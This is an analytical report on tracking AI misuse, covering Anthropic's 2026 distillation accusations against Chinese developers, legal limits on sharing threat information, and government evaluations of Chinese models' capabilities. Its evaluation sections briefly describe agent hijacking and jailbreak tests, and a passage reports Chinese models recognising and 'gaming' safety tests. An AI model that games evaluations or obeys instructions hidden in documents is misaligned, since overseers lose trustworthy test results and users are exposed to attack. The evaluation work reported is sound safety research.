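Public incident databases start from the harm rather than from a developer's traffic. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on news coverage, so its editors can record an event involving any company's model, even if nobody knows which model it was. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has studied incidents that people report online. This can bring in cases too minor for a newspaper, but also more cases that nobody has checked.

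Both approaches miss misuse that nobody outside the developer has recognised. OpenAI found that an Iranian operation had placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen media outlets since July 2025, under seven invented bylines. The articles were public, but readers had no obvious way to tell that they were connected or that the operators had used ChatGPT to edit them. GTG-1002's break-ins would have been even harder to find, since spies try not to leave visible damage and the victims have not come forward.

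Coverage is also uneven. Journalists write more about well-known companies and strange behaviour than about routine fraud, and databases edited mainly in English will miss many cases elsewhere. People who post about a chatbot's misbehaviour are often enthusiasts with large audiences. Some exaggerate, and screenshots are easy to fake or crop. A count based on their posts reflects which products they use more than which are the most dangerous.

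Other errors inflate the totals. Several articles about one event can be counted as several events unless someone merges them. After the makers of the PHP programming language released patches for two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by AI models, and none worked. Security researchers had to test each one to establish this, which a small team of database editors could not do.

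Trends are the least reliable part of these counts. Anthropic's models submitted visa applications in August 2025, but a chart based on publication dates would put them in the wrong year. It would also show a sudden rise in incidents in autumn 2026, though much of that rise came from increased disclosure. Developers' threat reports cause the same problem, because journalists cover them and database editors then record the coverage. GTG-1002 could appear in an Anthropic report, dozens of news stories and several databases, all based on the same unpublished logs.

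Databases are therefore more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur. Editors could make the counts more informative by recording when each event happened, when someone discovered it and who first reported it. They could also mark the entries that depend entirely on a developer's own account. Researchers could then look for trends among the cases that victims or other outsiders have confirmed.

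## Distillation campaigns and the sharing of findings between competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation, which here meant asking Claude questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic identified them by studying its own traffic, as it does to catch hackers and fraudsters, but these users were competitors and had not broken into its systems. Distillation is often legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected because it does not sell Claude in China and because, it said, the companies had used fraudulent accounts in breach of its terms of service.

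### Anthropic's evidence

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. It attributed nearly four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence specific to the company |
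|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and producing versions of politically sensitive queries that would satisfy censors | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
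| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product roadmap |

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a specific company with "high confidence". It used request metadata, which is the information that accompanies a request rather than its text, and compared internet addresses. In some cases, other companies told it that they had seen the same users behaving in the same way on their platforms. Anthropic explained these attributions much more fully than it did when it blamed China for the GTG-1002 hacking campaign.

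The strength of the evidence varies among the three companies. Shared payment methods suggest that one operator controlled many of the accounts attributed to DeepSeek, but only the metadata connects that operator to DeepSeek. For Moonshot, a match with an executive's public profile is good evidence that the executive used Claude, but weaker evidence that the company organised 3.4 million exchanges.

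The MiniMax users redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That looks like an organised effort, although a reseller moving its customers to the latest model could cause a similar shift.

Anthropic did not publish the metadata or the addresses, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. By the next day, when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) appeared in Fortune, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of the three companies. In court, the companies could have examined and challenged the evidence.

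As with GTG-1002, Anthropic does not say when the campaigns began or how long it took to detect them. It did detect MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic learned from its own logs which skills a competitor was working on. It could hardly have learned this from papers or company filings.

### Why volume alone is a weak signal

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account. Spread over three months, that would be about seven a day, and a programmer working with a coding agent could easily send more.

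The average number of exchanges per account also differed widely between the three companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out at roughly 3,400 to 17,000 exchanges each. The other two companies' accounts would then have averaged fewer than 600. A detector set to catch Moonshot's accounts by volume would probably have missed most of the others, and would also have flagged ordinary businesses that run their customer service on Claude.

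According to Anthropic, distillation is recognizable when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 24,000 fraudulent accounts are hidden among 10 million, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. All of these figures except the 24,000 are invented.

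- It correctly flags 95% of 24,000 accounts, or 22,800.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 9,976,000 accounts, or 99,760.
- It is therefore right about 22,800 of the 122,560 accounts it flags, or about 19%.

More than four in five of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Catching the remaining 5% of fraudulent accounts would barely lower that share. For half of the flagged accounts to be fraudulent, the detector would have to flag only about 0.23% of honest accounts instead of 1%.

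A second test helps much more. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 96% of the accounts that failed both tests would be fraudulent. This is a good reason to combine payment records, timing and metadata, as Anthropic did. In practice, though, the mistakes are often related. A large company that pays for hundreds of accounts with one card and uses them for the same repetitive job could fail several tests at once.

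### The replies

Lichtenberg's article included no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. On 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in a memo, writing that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. The State Department then named the three companies in a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

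The embassy's general denial does not weaken Anthropic's evidence, because it does not address the payment records or the metadata. An embassy also may not know what a private company's engineers have been doing.

Much of the public criticism concerned Anthropic's own conduct. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. An American company has also been accused of distilling a competitor's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training. These are good reasons to be sceptical of American companies' moral complaints, but they don't affect whether Anthropic identified the right users.

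### How much did the data help?

It is much harder to establish how much distillation improved the Chinese models than to establish that it took place. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that people wrongly treat Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed, so it has an interest in this claim.

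DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude seem unlikely to explain most of its models' general ability. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), which is a guess, the total would be 300 million tokens, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions. The exchanges could still have been valuable, because a fairly small set of worked solutions can teach a model a specific skill late in its training. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and grades can improve a model without adding much text.

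Anthropic's total of 13 million exchanges for MiniMax may include some that had nothing to do with training. US agencies later reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. The total does not separate exchanges with programmers who wanted working code from exchanges with engineers who were collecting training data.

The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the two versions. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

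Outsiders can look for traces of one model in another's published outputs. After DeepSeek updated its R1 model in 2025, independent experts alleged that it had distilled Google's Gemini, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a national security research institute in Washington. Similar wording is weak evidence on its own, because models also learn each other's phrasing from AI-written text on the web. It also cannot show how much worse R1 would have been without data from Gemini.

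### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A campaign against several developers is easier to recognise if they compare their findings, and the Frontier Model Forum already had a channel for this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three categories of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

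- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

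Only members receive the information. The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, and distillation does not clearly fit that purpose. Using fraudulent accounts could count as unauthorised access, but the most obvious harm is to the developer's revenue and its lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that distillation also endangers the public, because a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to have Claude's safeguards.

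On 16 February 2026, a week before Anthropic's accusation, the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

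On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, including distillation. FDD reports that they planned to work together to detect these campaigns and to publish their findings.

The Forum's progress report does not say how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly, and it describes no case in which one company fixed a flaw because another had warned it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every member contributes or one or two supply nearly all the warnings.

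Readers also cannot tell how independent the corroboration in Anthropic's account was. If another company looked into certain users because Anthropic had sent it their details, its agreement would be weaker evidence than if it had already suspected them.

Distillation is also an easy subject for competitors to cooperate on. A company that reports accounts a Chinese rival used for distillation helps itself and admits little fault, whereas reporting a dangerous flaw in its own model gives competitors something they could use against it. Successful cooperation on distillation would therefore be weak evidence that members share their more embarrassing findings.

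### The agencies' warning

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused six companies of targeting versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had already named.

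The agencies go further than Anthropic. They claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. They state the distillation itself as fact and qualify only the claim about the government's knowledge. They do not accuse the government of ordering it.

The warning includes some details that Anthropic had not published. For example, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. But the section on attribution mostly lists models and skills, with little explanation of how the agencies connected the activity to each company.

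The agencies' headline figure of "billions of tokens" across millions of exchanges is also vague. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be enough to reach that total on their own, so the figure does not show how much more the government found.

The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek had released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the period would still be wrong.

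Another list, of models that Moonshot distilled, includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. None of this disproves the main allegation, but any single entry in the lists may be unreliable.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but buying a model's answers is cheap compared with training one. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. The data could have saved DeepSeek far more than it cost, but that saving is much harder to calculate.

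### Acting on suspicion

The agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and the services that route requests to different models compare what they see. They also suggest that developers subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Developers could shorten the reasoning they show, vary its style or move suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

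In the illustration above, more than 80% of the affected customers would be honest. A developer that bans an honest customer by mistake will probably receive a complaint and can correct the error, but if it secretly gives that customer worse answers, the customer may never find out.

Outside researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers, because someone testing a model often sends thousands of similar questions at all hours. If a weaker model then answers their questions, they could publish its score under the stronger model's name. Developers could avoid some of these errors by exempting known evaluators and changing answers only when several kinds of evidence indicate distillation.

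### The House report

Two Republican-led House committees investigated for seven months and concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They published their results on 20 November in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The House Homeland Security Committee, which jointly ran the investigation, lists the agencies' September warning among its sources. The investigators also held classified briefings and consulted frontier developers. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so all three publications may rest partly on the same company evidence and can't be counted as independent confirmations. The House report's classified annex may contain better evidence, but the public can't judge it.

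The committees also found that American companies were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these as data-labelling companies, which prepare examples for developers to train on. Because Chinese developers can openly buy some of the help they need, it is harder to tell how much of their progress came from distillation and to estimate how far their models lag behind.

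The investigators had better information about how American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

For the wider market, the committees relied partly on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the American token requests OpenRouter handled in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this could greatly understate total use, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines. But OpenRouter's customers may be unusually interested in cheap models, so the 60% figure cannot be applied to the whole economy.

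The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, and better sharing of threat information. Uren supports their call for a stronger American open-weight industry but finds them "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks of Chinese models. The committees warn that ordinary security tests might miss problems, but Uren points out that this is probably true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats Chinese models' outputs as untrusted.

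### Antitrust law and the 2015 Act

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing, because competitors could use shared commercial information to fix prices or jointly exclude a customer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cybersecurity cooperation was unlikely to break antitrust law. But according to FDD, their statement did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices.

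An internet address used in an attack is fairly safe to share under this guidance. Evidence of distillation is riskier to share, since much of it concerns what customers bought, how much they used it and how they paid. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but FDD thinks AI companies need new guidance specific to distillation.

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a government-led centre where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and with federal agencies. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, said there was no timeline for setting it up.

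The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more strongly than the 2014 guidance. It shields them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

The Act's coverage of distillation is uncertain. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. A developer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply to these campaigns because they use fraudulent accounts, but its lawyers might not want to rely on that argument. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He said he would still "absolutely"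 add distillation attacks.

As of 23 November 2026, the Act was in force only until 11 December, under a stopgap funding law passed in September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It had already lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate's 50–46 vote in July was not enough to start debate on its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, will support a long extension only if it stops federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

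Companies can keep sharing information if the Act lapses, but its protections would not apply to anything new they share. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that private exchanges could collapse without the Act. Daniel has seen little change in sharing so far, which suggests that the warning is too strong for short lapses. But his members already had sharing arrangements, and he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share.

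The AI developers began cooperating on distillation only in April 2026, so they are more like the newcomers he describes. On 20 November, the Government Accountability Office reported experts' concerns that companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, with uncertainty about liability a key reason.

A ten-year extension would remove the deadline but might not settle whether the Act covers distillation. The House bill would add a legal definition of AI and update the sharing procedures, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* does not list distillation among the changes.

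## Judging the strength of Chinese models since DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced its own models of this kind only four months earlier. American technology companies briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Officials in Washington had reason to ask how well they understood the competition.

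Senior officials had received some of their information from OpenAI, which had a stake in how its lead was judged. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reported this in an AI-assisted digest of its own coverage and treated DeepSeek's R1 as a challenge to the estimate.

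Judged by release dates, the estimate was about right. R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-mini. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, R1 scores about 139, between o1-mini at 137 and the full version of o1, released in December 2024, at 143. OpenAI's real lead may have been longer if it had better unreleased models. The surprise probably had more to do with a fairly small Chinese company catching up despite American limits on chip exports, and then giving the model away.

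Anyone who followed DeepSeek's publications had two months' warning of R1. The company released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In late December it published V3, the general model on which it built R1, with a long technical report.

### What the $6 million covered

The V3 report also contained the figure that alarmed investors, a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek said that training V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and it assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

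The figure covers only the final training run of V3. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Many commentators still quoted $6 million as the cost of catching up with OpenAI.

An outsider can check whether the claim is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six computing operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

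6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists almost the same total. Dividing it by 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. That rate is ordinary, so the hours are believable for one successful run. Only DeepSeek knows how many runs failed first, though anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded file.

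### How an outsider tests a released model

CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models by downloading them and running them on rented servers, so the developer cannot see the questions or substitute a better model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Setup affects the results; GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for them.

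The evaluators then give every model the same tools and a similar token budget, and combine the results with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model answers correctly with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The evaluators find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the fit accounts for question difficulty, CAISI can compare models that have taken different sets of tests.

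CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Security tests measure how easily someone can turn the model against its user or get it to help with a crime. In a hijacking test, evaluators hide malicious instructions in an email or document that an agent has to read. In a jailbreak test, they try public jailbreaks. The results for an open-weight model are a lower bound on the risk of misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

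### CAISI's results

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

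The announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His department promotes American AI and has an interest in that conclusion, so it is better to look at the scores than the quotations. CAISI's later publications have been drier in tone. In December 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, though it slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests.

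CAISI's clearest disagreement with a developer was over V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, having chosen the benchmarks before it saw the results. It placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only about two months old.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
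|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shown to few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |

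V4 Pro does best on well-known public tests, which suggests that DeepSeek trained it on similar questions. But the hacking puzzles are also public, and it does badly on them, so such training can't fully explain its uneven results. It also seems weaker at long tasks with tools.

GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, did better. CAISI rated it similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a benchmark Z.ai could not have trained for. This was well below even Opus 4.6's score.

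CAISI keeps PortBench private to stop developers from training on it. Its results are the best evidence that a developer has inflated its scores, but they are also the hardest to check because nobody outside CAISI can rerun the test.

### UK AISI on cyber tasks

Britain measures the gap between open-weight and frontier models because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before someone releases an open-weight model with dangerous hacking skills. Nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured through most of 2025.

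UK AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best cyber models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In the second, models attacked simulated networks from start to finish. The best known of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gives this comparison less weight.

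It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up for them. The open models were much cheaper to run at advertised prices. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

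These results are provisional. K3's overall cyber rating is based on that single set of browser flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the test in the joint assessment, but CAISI had given it 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

### Epoch AI's estimates of the lag

Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models and found that the open-weight models had trailed by an average of 4 months since January. The best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons largely overlap.

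The latest estimate of the gap is longer again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026) cites an Epoch AI report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. Nobody has yet measured a gap that large among the newest models.

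### Why the estimates differ

Answers for a single model can differ widely, as they do for GLM-5.2. The general index in this table comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts the company's scores into months.

| Who judged GLM-5.2 | On what | Comparable model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, its developer | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
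| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber overall | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two government institutes arrived at the same American model using different short cyber tests, which is good evidence for that row. Most of the remaining variation comes from the choice of task. Chinese models are closest to the frontier in mathematics and furthest behind on long tasks.

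The definition of a lag matters almost as much. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the nearest stronger American model, which makes it too short, from the nearest weaker one, which makes it too long, or by comparing smooth trend lines.

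Kimi K2.6 is a good example. It came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index.

- Gemini 3 Pro, which is slightly stronger at 153.5, had come out five months earlier.
- GPT-5, which is slightly weaker at 150.0, had come out more than eight months earlier.
- The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. According to Epoch AI, the frontier gains 14 points a year, so K2.6 was a little over five months behind the trend.

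The same ambiguity affects the four-month figure from May. The average gap was 8 points, which would be almost seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares that 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage of a score, which is even harder to interpret. On an easy test, where all models score close to 100%, even a large difference in ability produces a gap of only a few per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. But on the Artificial Analysis index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%.

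Sources also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's May chart, which shows a widening gap, with one from Artificial Analysis, which shows a steady gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI uses harder tests, some of them private, which could explain the difference without any bias. Artificial Analysis has since added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the recent widening on its index is due to the change in method.

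### What the tests cannot show

All these comparisons use models that developers have released or lent to a tester. Chinese and American laboratories could both have much better models in private, so the gap between the best models in existence might be longer or shorter than any published figure.

Outside evaluators also cannot test military versions of the models. The Washington Times reports that researchers have linked an underwater data centre off Hainan, which supports DeepSeek-based systems, to Chinese military and defence entities. This suggests who may be using the models, but does not show how capable they could become with further training on classified data.

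Evaluators can measure what a model costs to use by running it, but this tells them very little about what it cost to build. Whether a Chinese model is cheaper to use than an American one also depends on the comparison. In September 2025, CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar work. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

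Training towards a test can raise a model's score without improving much else, and distillation can have a similar effect. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones, so benchmarks understate the gap. Results from PortBench fit this argument, but it is a single test of one skill.

Safety tests have a further problem, because Chinese models are beginning to show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. SCMP's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that a Singapore-based laboratory found this awareness rising from almost nothing to near American levels within months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described its test scenario as probably fictional. This casts more doubt on reassuring results about behaviour than on high mathematics scores,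 which a model can't fake.

### Is Chinese progress underestimated?

Part of the case that Americans underestimate China is based on how people use Chinese models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that free models attract developers, whose improvements then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, a kind of growth that a benchmark run on the day of release would not measure.

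Adoption does not always track capability, however. Kimi K2 Thinking was a better model than R1, but it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first. And a variant of Qwen that answers customer questions more cheaply does not bring Alibaba much closer to the frontier.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, thinks the more common mistake is to overestimate China. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, she examines six popular reasons for believing that China is catching up or winning. People who hold these beliefs, she argues, mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. Three of the reasons concern what goes into building a model:

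- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips.
- Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- The Chinese state collects enormous amounts of data. But developers on both sides train first on much the same, mostly Western, internet, and recent gains have come increasingly from later training on specialised material.

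Her point about electricity is strong. Her point about researchers is weaker because it leaves out those who trained in China and never left. DeepSeek's success is the usual evidence of their ability.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it felt safe to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she argues, the answer is always "larger", so the Chinese threat becomes a permanent argument against regulation. The reaction to Kimi K3 supports her argument. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took the model as proof that the country must not slow AI development with excessive regulation.

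The measurements support part of each view. Chinese models improved quickly in the first half of 2026, and four months gives a hospital very little time to fix its computers before attackers can download a model with new hacking skills. But nearly all the independent estimates put Chinese models at least three months behind. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would fit within any of those gaps, so opposing a pause of that length because of China requires evidence about unreleased models.

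### Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

Better estimates of a rival's strength sound like an obvious good, since a developer that wrongly fears being overtaken may cut corners for no reason. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the precipice* (2013) that better information can also make a race more dangerous. Their model has these parts:

- Several teams race to build a powerful technology. Each has a capability *c*, which is a matter of luck.
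- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's technology causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 1 if a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

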